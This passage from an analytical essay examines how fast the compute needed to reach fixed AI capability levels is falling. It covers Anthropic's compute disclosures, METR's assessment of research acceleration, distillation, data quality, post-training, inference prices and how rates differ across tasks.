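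Part of Pachocki's argument for using loss still holds. Loss is available before reinforcement learning begins, and it can give early warning of abilities that nobody has yet tested for. Kaplan would keep it for that purpose, alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

### Most Claude models took under 10^26 operations

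Anthropic's statement about compute was less detailed than its figures for loss. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute. He attributed many recent gains to better methods, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. The 10^26 figure includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the Mythos and Fable models could still have used more, because the statement covers only "most" models.

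The effect of such overestimates on published rates depends on which models they concern. If outsiders doubled the compute of every model, the rate would stay the same because it is a ratio. The rate changes when the errors differ between older and newer models. Suppose that an old model took 10^26 operations and a new one matched it a year later with 10^25:

| Estimate for the old model | Estimate for the new model | Measured fall in a year |
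|---|---|---|
| 10^26 (correct) | 10^25 (correct) | 10-fold |
| 10^26 (correct) | 4 × 10^25 (too high) | 2.5-fold |
| 4 × 10^26 (too high) | 10^25 (correct) | 40-fold |
| 4 × 10^26 (too high) | 4 × 10^25 (too high) | 10-fold |

If outsiders mainly overestimated the compute used for the newest Claude models, studies that include those models will tend to understate progress. But Anthropic did not say how the size of the errors changed over time, so its statement doesn't establish the direction of the bias.

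In studies that draw a line through the models that used the least compute, a model may be left off the line if its compute is overestimated. This makes progress look too slow if the missing model belonged near the end of the line, and too fast if it belonged near the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed on the line in Scher's analysis, but if outsiders overestimated its compute, the reduction from Grok 3 was larger than the estimated tenfold.

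Errors in estimates of compute growth can also affect studies that remove this growth from total progress. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, attributed a factor of 4 in the 14-fold yearly growth of effective compute to larger training runs, which left a factor of 3.5 for better methods. If training compute had really grown only threefold a year, better methods would account for a factor of about 4.7.

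Outside researchers can't use Anthropic's statement to correct individual estimates because it gives only an upper limit and doesn't identify the models below that limit.

### Legal thresholds set in operations

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 training operations to define the frontier models their safety requirements cover. Such a law can miss a very capable model if its developer trained it efficiently. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on this threshold alone.

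Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and so has more of them between the two thresholds. Anthropic can't confirm this without its competitors' compute figures.

If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls threefold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about two years of improvement in methods. It offsets one year if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, and less than seven months if it falls 60-fold a year.

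According to 凤凰网, Kaplan claims that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. Earlier arguments about compute limits mostly concerned followers, who might reproduce an old ability with less compute. If Kaplan is right, a law using this threshold could miss the most capable new models as well as low-compute copies of older ones.

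backslashN worries that the disclosure undermines international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish better methods because inspectors would be watching every group of chips large enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than its designers assumed, unmonitored groups could become dangerous sooner. That would still require other developers to obtain methods as good as Anthropic's, which a statement about compute doesn't give them.

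Limits on a developer's total compute might remain useful even if limits on single runs do not. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR much more information than it made public. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, and scores for unreleased models. They found that Anthropic's index scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

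METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training runs could still have kept growing at their old pace and added as much capability as before, while something else caused the acceleration. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, although other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

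If index scores rise twice as fast, the yearly factor by which the compute needed for a fixed task falls may much more than double. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, as the Rosetta Stone paper assumes for training compute. Doubling the yearly rise in the score then squares the yearly growth in effective compute. Using Whitfill and colleagues' figures, we would go from 14-fold growth to 196-fold. If training compute still grew fourfold, better methods would have to contribute a factor of 49 instead of 3.5.

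METR judges that the true acceleration could plausibly be closer to 1.3 or 3 than to 2. On the same assumptions, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 8 a year with an acceleration of 1.3, and about 690 with 3. METR did not publish this calculation, and the starting figures do not describe Anthropic specifically. The calculation also assumes that each point on the index takes the same proportional increase in compute. If points at the top take a smaller increase, these rates are too high.

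METR notes two other reasons for caution. The index focuses on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster. However, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index has sometimes understated changes in what models can do in practice.

The finding also depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at released models could see normal progress apart from a single jump at Mythos. Including the newest internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

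### Google DeepMind's account

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that its research showed no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, so the score is weak evidence of better methods.

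The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different emphasis a month later. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) describes an interview in which he said that AI's help in developing its successors was driving the recent leap in Google's models. Both accounts could be right if they refer to different models, since Google had released four new versions of Gemini in recent months. To test either explanation, researchers would need each version's score and training compute.

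### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its broad conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but readers can't reproduce how it reached those conclusions from the data. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same access might have reached a different estimate. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially costly and could help other developers go faster.

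METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That access allowed METR to challenge Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which it judged had understated the acceleration in AI development.

Each company also chooses what to disclose. OpenAI published losses on its own code, and outsiders need permission to test other models on that code. Anthropic published scores on an index that includes internal benchmarks, and an upper limit on compute for an unspecified majority of its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam complains that Anthropic has released less detailed data than OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs in everyday work inside the company. Naam found that OpenAI's models handled much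 shorter tasks in such work than expected from benchmark-based forecasts. Measuring the compute needed for a fixed level of performance on real work could therefore give yet another rate of reduction.

Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access similar to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the evaluators will check measures including how the company divides its compute. That could show whether more compute is going to experiments or to training, but calculating how fast the compute needed for a fixed task is falling would also require knowing the compute used for individual models that reach the same threshold.

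## Which computation is counted

Even someone with full access to a developer's records would have to decide which operations to count towards a model, and that choice can greatly change how fast the compute needed to reach a threshold seems to fall.

### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, used distillation to shrink BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The smaller model, DistilBERT, had 40% fewer weights and kept 97% of BERT's score on GLUE. Epoch AI repeats a claim that training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

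The 3% figure appears to come from a comparison with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Sanh and colleagues used 8 GPUs for about 90 hours, or about 720 GPU-hours. They mention that RoBERTa took 1,024 GPUs for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours, and 720 is 2.9% of that. They give no figure for BERT itself.

Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020) estimate in *ELECTRA* that training the standard BERT took 6.4 × 10^19 operations. The conversion in Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts DistilBERT's 720 GPU-hours of training at about 9.7 × 10^19 operations. The figure would be about a quarter of that if the GPUs used a slower number format, but Sanh and colleagues don't specify the format.

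| Assumption | Student's compute, relative to BERT | Student and teacher together |
|---|---|---|
| The 3% claim is correct | 3% | 103% |
| Estimate from GPU-hours | about 40% to 150% | about 140% to 250% |

Either way, counting the teacher removes the saving, because Sanh and colleagues could not have trained DistilBERT without BERT.

Clark and colleagues achieved a similar reduction in computation without a teacher model. BERT learns only from the tokens its developers hide, about 15% of those it reads. In ELECTRA, a small helper network replaces some tokens with plausible alternatives, and the main network learns from every token by judging whether it was replaced. Counting the helper network, a small ELECTRA model used 1.4 × 10^18 operations, about 45 times fewer than BERT, and reached 97% of BERT's GLUE score.

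A teacher can still save compute overall if it has many students. If training the teacher takes T operations and training each of its n students takes S, the compute per student is S + T/n. Suppose a small model takes 10^24 operations to train in the ordinary way, or 2 × 10^23 with a teacher that took 10^25. With one student, distillation takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training. It breaks even at about 13 students, and with 100 students it takes less than a third as much.

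Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion from experiments on models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Distillation used compute more efficiently than ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Even then, the advantage disappeared once the student's compute reached a threshold, which was higher for larger students. A stronger teacher sometimes produced a worse student, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

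Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has generated, raises the same accounting problem. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes about 6. If a model with 100 billion weights generates a trillion tokens to train a model with 10 billion weights, generating the text takes 2 × 10^23 operations and training on it takes 6 × 10^22. Counting only the smaller model's training leaves out more than three-quarters of the total, even before adding the compute used to train the larger model.

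### Why distillation helps followers more than leaders

Followers can leave out the teacher's compute because another developer has already trained the teacher. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so it would have to train its own teacher. It might do so anyway, to sell a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have partly distilled its o3 model from the larger GPT-4.5.

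How much pretraining compute a follower saves through distillation depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by multiple powers of ten on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest Qwen2.5 version, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 84% on MATH, compared with 97% for DeepSeek-R1, but only 34% on GPQA, compared with 72%.

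Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, which is probably not enough to make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Leaders can also keep their best models private. A rate of catch-up that includes distilled models therefore depends partly on what leaders release, and could slow without any change in training methods.

### Better data

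In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data explain most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's larger training set, which includes vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay heavily for such data. The data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of it came from large AI developers.

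Millidge relies on experience and gives no detailed measurements, but the published rates are high enough to make the argument plausible. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, and the differences in design seem too small to explain such a large gain.

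Millidge suggested training old and new designs on old and new data to see where the gains came from, and *pretraining progress is mostly data* later did this with small models. New data alone gave a 12-fold gain and new design alone a 3.7-fold gain, but the two together gave only about 15-fold, so data's share of the total depends on which change is made first. If the data change first, they account for 92% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the new design adds only a factor of 1.25. If the design changes first, the new data add a factor of about 4, which is 52% of the gain on the same scale.

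Synthetic data can't explain all of the progress. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate about the causes of progress, gives a HellaSwag example in which the computation needed fell more than tenfold without distillation or synthetic data. Epoch AI also notes that some studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast progress. Better filtering of ordinary web pages could still explain much of the progress that synthetic data doesn't. The 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues attributed most progress to needing less data rather than fewer weights, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result.

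Whether better data count as a better method depends on where the data come from. A filter is a procedure that anyone can run on the same web pages, so it makes sense to count it as a method and include the compute it uses. Answers that developers pay doctors and scientists to write are an extra input, more like a bigger budget. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are harder to classify because the tasks and the training method are of little use without each other.

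Savings from data may also be limited to the tasks researchers test. Millidge expects Llama 2 to answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008 better than Qwen3, but no benchmark covers such posts. In the small-model experiment, a varied collection that included patents, legal opinions and computer code gave worse results than an older set of web pages recommended by Reddit users. The benchmark consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of legal or programming knowledge might have reversed the ranking.

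### Post-training

Davidson and colleagues found that most techniques used after pretraining were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and that fine-tuning for them usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. Many of the techniques also use more compute for each answer:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
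| Scoring each step of candidate solutions, instead of only the result | About 8 on a mathematics test | 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Running the model as an agent that can learn from failed attempts | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
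| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific text and taking the most common of many answers | Over 2,000 on two mathematics tests | 10% | Over 64 times |

These are one-off gains on particular tests, so they don't give a yearly rate. The technique in the second row also needs a teacher model, whose training compute the table leaves out.

Reasoning models brought a more general gain, which Ho and Berg estimated in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve linking the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores. From this curve, they estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training, on GPQA. Across several models and tests, the gain was around 10-fold, with estimates ranging from 1-fold to 100-fold.

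For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the total gain, so if that gain was a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute of these early reasoning models, but longer thinking made 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection.

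Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 Sonnet in more than reasoning training. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families also have too few models for a reliable curve. DeepSeek's models are especially hard to compare because its non-reasoning model, V3, learned partly from an early version of its reasoning model, R1.

Nobody has a reliable yearly rate of improvement for post-training, mainly because developers disclose so little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI found one figure, threefold a year, in Anthropic's safety policy, but Anthropic calls it informal and gives no reasoning for it. The missing data matter more as post-training grows. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes to OpenAI's decision to do more post-training on a smaller model.

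Leaving out post-training can make progress look too fast. Suppose an old model took 10^25 operations, nearly all for pretraining, and a new one matches its performance with 10^24 for pretraining and another 10^24 for reinforcement learning. Total computation fell fivefold, but counting only pretraining would show a tenfold fall.

### Trading training for longer reasoning

Longer reasoning can partly make up for less training, so a model can reach a given threshold with different combinations of training and inference compute, which form a curve. For example, Model A might take 10^25 operations to train and 10^14 for each answer, while Model B reaches the same score with 10^24 for training and 2 × 10^15 for each answer.

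| Number of answers | Total for Model A | Total for Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| 10 billion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 |

Model B uses less total compute than Model A until each has given about 4.7 billion answers. If Model B came out a year after Model A, a study of training compute would report a tenfold fall and a study of inference compute a 20-fold rise. Scher accepted in the comments on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* that this trade between training and inference compute could make it improper to compare models that use very different amounts of inference compute.

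Developers often make the opposite trade, training a small model on far more text than the amount that makes the best use of training compute. This raises training compute but reduces the compute needed for each answer. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, leading models may train on up to 100 times more text than is optimal for their size. Their training compute is therefore more than the minimum needed for their scores. If developers have moved further in this direction over time, studies of released models will have understated how fast that minimum fell.

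The number of tokens a model uses is also an incomplete measure of inference compute. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of a set of university-level mathematics problems. o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, nearly nine times fewer. But if GPT-5.2 used five times as many operations per token, computation fell only about 1.7-fold.

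### What prices add

Developers rarely publish their models' inference compute, so most studies track prices instead. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* set score thresholds on six benchmarks and found the cheapest model that reached each one at each date. Prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. For example, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4 beat its GPQA score for $0.12. Those two prices imply about a 27-fold fall a year, while a line through the prices of all the cheapest models gives a 40-fold fall.

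The study excluded reasoning models because they write so many tokens that a price per token would be misleading. For other models, the cost of running a whole benchmark fell at broadly the same rate as the price per token. The two rates differed most for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the full cost fell 200-fold.

Different ways of fitting the same prices can give very different rates of decline. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every* gives three halving times for prices on Aider Polyglot, a coding benchmark, depending on how the line is fitted. They are 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, equivalent to yearly price declines by factors of about 31, 370 and 3,200.

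Prices can also fall because chips improve or sellers accept lower profits. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributes a factor of about 3 to better methods after removing the effects of hardware and competition. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 for everything else. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* reports that prices for openly licensed models fell more slowly and more evenly than prices overall, which suggests that market conditions explain some of the steepest drops.

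Some of the remaining fall comes from distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that inference has become cheaper mainly because developers distil ever-better leading models into "mini" versions. A mini model uses fewer operations for each answer, but its low price depends on someone having trained a much larger model.

Token prices fall more slowly if performance isn't held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly 2.9-fold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years among economy models (1.9-fold a year) and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones (1.6-fold a year). Newer models within each group tend to be better, so these figures understate what buyers gained.

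Counting the operations that chips can perform doesn't solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a finding from November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' capacity for 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. The agent work possible per unit of rated capacity therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Chips better suited to the job could explain this even if each task still takes the same number of operations.

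### Failed runs and research experiments

Published training figures usually cover only the final run, but according to Epoch AI, developers use most of their compute on experiments. Suppose an old model took 10^25 operations for its final run and 4 × 10^25 for experiments, and a new model with the same performance took 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. The final run needs ten times less compute, but the whole project needs only 2.4 times less.

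Finding a better method may also take more compute than it used to. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that used significant resources, the compute required doubled each year.

The computation used in the final run is the better figure for someone who wants to reproduce a model using published methods, since others have already done the experiments. The computation used in the whole project matters more for someone trying to discover those methods. Counting only final runs also misses a useful kind of progress. OpenAI points out that some improvements let a model train well under a wider range of settings. These improvements save compute by preventing failed runs, even if the successful run takes as many operations as before.

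### Number formats

A FLOP count usually gives an operation on 8-bit numbers the same weight as one on 32-bit numbers, though the 8-bit operation is less precise and much cheaper to run. Epoch AI does not adjust for this in its database. If a developer switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and the chips run twice as fast, the training time and cost halve but the FLOP count stays the same. If the model also learns slightly less from each step because of the lower precision, and therefore needs 10% more operations, the count rises by 10% while the time falls by 45%.

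The number format matters even more when researchers estimate compute from GPU-hours, as with DistilBERT. They multiply the time by the chip's top speed, which depends on the format, and by the share of that speed the chip probably reached. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose estimate could vary fourfold depending on the format. Sources also disagree on whether multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as one operation or two. A study that takes an old model's compute from a source that counts two and a new model's from a source that counts one will find a twofold saving even if both models used the same computation.

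## Comparing rates across tasks and domains

Forecasters often want one rate of compute reduction for AI as a whole, or a rate for a task that nobody has measured. Using a rate from image recognition or language for either purpose makes sense only if the compute needed for most tasks falls at roughly the same pace.

The published figures range from almost no progress to an eightfold fall each year. The rows for Atari games and the walking robot in the table below come from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). The other rows come from the main studies of solvers, retrained networks and released models.

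| Domain | Threshold | Resource counted | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet's accuracy | Training operations | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Language | Many levels of loss, through one fitted equation | Training operations | 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Translation | Seq2Seq's level | Training operations | 2014–2017 | 3.9 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero's level | Training operations | 1 year | 8 |
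| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of 3.28 | Seconds on eight GPUs | 2024–2026 | Nearly 7 |
| Atari games | Median score of DQN, an early program | Frames of play | 2015–2019 | 2.2 |
| Simulated walking robot | Score of 400 | Frames of simulation | 2018–2020 | 6.3 |
| Chess | Strength of the 2021 Stockfish | Computation while playing | 2013–2021 | 1.5 |
| Linear programming | One planning problem solved | Running time, with hardware gains removed | 1988–2003 | 2.0 |
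| SAT | Competition problems solved | Running time | Years up to 2013 | 1.05 to 1.15 |

Only the first four rows count training operations, and even those are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths. The two long records give factors of 1.7 and 2.7, while the two short ones give 3.9 and 8. A short record often begins and ends with famous systems. The translation record, for example, ends with the Transformer, so it leaves out any slower years that followed.

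Measured progress can also depend on which resource is counted, because different resources can move in opposite directions. According to Dorner, DQN trained on 200 million frames per Atari game in 2015, which took 9.5 days. In 2019, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. The number of frames rose 100-fold while the training time fell 19-fold. MuZero also played much better, so neither figure is a rate at fixed performance.

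### Samples in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning program learns by trial and error in a game or simulation. Each step gives it one sample, a record of what it did and what happened next. A computer can simulate billions of steps quickly, but a real robot collects samples slowly and may break while doing so. Dorner therefore measured how quickly the number of samples needed for a fixed score had fallen. If a method needs S samples, its sample efficiency is 1/S, so halving the samples doubles the efficiency.

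Dorner read the number of samples off the training curves in published papers and ran no experiments. The tasks were a set of 57 Atari games and nine simulated physics tasks, such as making a two-legged "cheetah" run. In some physics tasks the program receives the exact positions and speeds of the robot's parts, and in others it receives only pixels, which is harder.

| Task | Input | Doubling time of sample efficiency in months, from the lowest threshold to the highest |
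|---|---|---|
| Atari, median of 57 games | Pixels | 10.8, 9.9, 15.4, 17.8 |
| Walker2D | Exact state | 14.6, 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | Exact state | 8.8, 7.3 |
| Humanoid | Exact state | 6.5, 4.8 |
| Hopper | Exact state | 24, 8 |
| Ant | Exact state | 16.4, 11.6 |
| Walker Walk | Pixels | 4.5, 3.9, 3.8 |
| Cheetah Run | Pixels | 3.7, 8.5, 9.2 |
| Ball in Cup Catch | Pixels | 4.0, 3.9, 3.8 |
| Finger Spin | Pixels | 4.0, 4.1, 4.3 |

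These doubling times range from 3.7 to 24 months, or yearly factors of 9.5 to 1.4, within one study of a single field. They averaged 11 months for the physics tasks with exact state and 5 months for those with pixels. Dorner considers the rates for the pixel tasks less reliable because those tasks date only from 2018.

The rate of progress also depends on the threshold, but not in a consistent direction. On ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress at harder thresholds. Progress was also faster at the higher score on all five tasks with exact state. The difference was largest for Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the rate at the higher score was three times the rate at the lower one. On Atari and Cheetah Run, progress was slower at the highest threshold than at the lowest. Correcting a rate for the difficulty of its threshold therefore requires studying that particular task.

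The fitting method can matter even more. For the highest Atari threshold, the best known result changed only once in three years. Dorner's main method, which records the best known result each time a new paper appears, gives a doubling time of 17.8 months. With the same few results, fitting only the record-setting ones gives 1.2 months, and following the record continuously up to August 2020 gives 42.6 months. These doubling times correspond to yearly factors of 1.6, about 1,000 and 1.2.

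A program that needs fewer samples also doesn't necessarily need less compute. Researchers made an Atari program called Rainbow more than ten times as sample-efficient, mainly by updating its network more often for each frame. One such version used 32 times as much compute per sample. If a program needs a tenth of the frames but uses 32 times as much compute on each, its total compute rises about threefold. Dorner thinks most of the improvements in the study added much less compute than this, but did not measure how much they added.

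The Rainbow result also shows that a rate can depend on what researchers are trying to do. The program dated from 2017, and the later gain came from new settings rather than a new idea. People had mostly tuned Atari programs for their final score, since extra frames were very easy to generate. When some researchers tried to reduce the number of frames, they found that they could use far fewer, which had probably been possible for two years.

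None of these trends can continue for long. If the trend for Walker Walk had continued, within six and a half years a program could have learned to reach a score of 400 from a single frame, which Dorner considers almost certainly impossible.

### Averaging several tasks

Even if researchers had comparable rates for every task, they would still have to decide how to combine them. Suppose two tasks each need 100 units of compute. A year later, one needs 50 units (a 2-fold fall) and the other needs 2 (a 50-fold fall).

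| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much cheaper is it to do both tasks once? | 200 / 52 | 3.8-fold |
| What is the typical proportional fall? | Square root of 2 × 50 (the geometric mean) | 10-fold |
| What is the average of the two factors? | (2 + 50) / 2 (the arithmetic mean) | 26-fold |
| How much has the slower task improved? | The smaller factor | 2-fold |

The first answer suits someone with a fixed list of tasks, and it depends on how much compute each task used at the start. If the task whose compute fell more slowly had accounted for 180 of the original 200 units, the total would have fallen only 2.2-fold.

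The arithmetic mean is right for someone who responds to the change by doing much more of the task that now needs much less computation, even though one large factor dominates it. Suppose this person now uses 50 units of computation on each task, doing the first task once and the second 25 times. With last year's methods, the first task would have taken 100 units and the second 2,500. The total would have been 2,600 units instead of 100, so the reduction is 26-fold.

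The geometric mean averages the rates on a logarithmic scale and doesn't depend on how much anyone spends on each task. It is the natural choice for describing how methods improve across a group of tasks. Scher's weighted average across thresholds was a geometric mean.

The smallest factor matters when a project cannot begin until there is enough computation for all of its tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a similar point about automating AI research or the wider economy, where timing will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires.

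An average rate of improvement can also slow down even when the rate for each task stays constant. If each task improves at its first-year rate for a second year, the two will need 25 and 0.04 units. The total then falls from 52 to about 25, or 2.1-fold, compared with 3.8-fold in the first year, because the slow task now accounts for nearly all of the computation.

### Which tasks people measure

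These averages describe only the sampled tasks, which researchers rarely choose at random. Dorner picked popular tasks because they had enough published results, but warns that tasks probably become popular partly because people keep making progress on them. Benchmarks for physical robots had very few results to study. One 2018 benchmark paper had 31 citations, but only one of the citing papers reported a result on the benchmark's tasks. If slow progress makes researchers lose interest in a task, they may never produce the data needed to show that progress was slow.

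The lifespan of a benchmark creates a similar bias. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models all score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish them. Developers then move to a harder one. Suppose the compute needed for some task stays flat for five years, falls tenfold a year for two years while developers compete on a new benchmark, and then stays flat for another three. A study that uses the benchmark's scores would report that compute fell by a factor of 10 a year, although the average over the whole decade is only a factor of 1.6 a year.

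Measurements also become less precise as models approach the top of a test. METR used to estimate that its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was accurate to within a factor of about 2 in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the uncertainty interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where its limits lay.

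Developers also train models for the abilities that benchmarks test. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Work with no quick, automatic check is harder to train for and to include in a study. Ho of Epoch AI accepts that studies could therefore overstate the rate of progress, but thinks this calls for only slightly more scepticism, because models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

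Funding matters as well, because a yearly rate depends on how much work people do in a year. METR estimated that each further 1% speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun takes about $2,500 of labour, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that price, halving the training time would take about 70 such steps, or roughly $175,000 of labour. For the same task and the same available savings, the yearly speed-up factor would be 2 if people did this work in one year and 1.07 if they spread it over ten.

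Ajeya Cotra allowed for some of these effects in a 2020 forecast of when AI might transform the economy. Hernandez and Brown had found a halving time of 16 months for image recognition, but Cotra assumed two to three years for the compute needed to train a transformative system. Researchers could test changes directly on ImageNet and see at once whether they helped, but they could not do this for a transformative system because nobody yet knew how to build one. Over ten years, a 16-month halving time cuts compute 180-fold, while Cotra's assumption cuts it 10- to 32-fold. The adjustment was a judgement, since no one had measured how much slower progress is on tasks without a benchmark.

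### Text prediction and context length

Two measures of the same models can also improve at very different rates. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho contrasts how well language models predict text with their context length, the amount of text they can take in at once. Prediction improved fairly steadily, while context length grew slowly until FlashAttention appeared around 2022 and then increased sharply.

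The difference makes sense given what limited each measure. Many small improvements in data, design and training can each lower a model's loss a little. Context length had a more specific obstacle, which was memory. In a standard Transformer, each token looks at every earlier one, and the usual software stored a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens needs a million entries. A text of 100,000 tokens needs 10 billion, which take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes each, and a model uses many such tables. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks and never stores all of it.

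A researcher who set the threshold at a certain loss would find that the compute needed fell gradually over these years. One who set it at "can read a 300-page book" would find that no practical amount of compute was enough until the task suddenly became possible. Neither result would predict the other well. The jump also wouldn't appear as a drop in FLOP, because the limit had been memory, which FLOP counts don't include.

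### The case for a general rate

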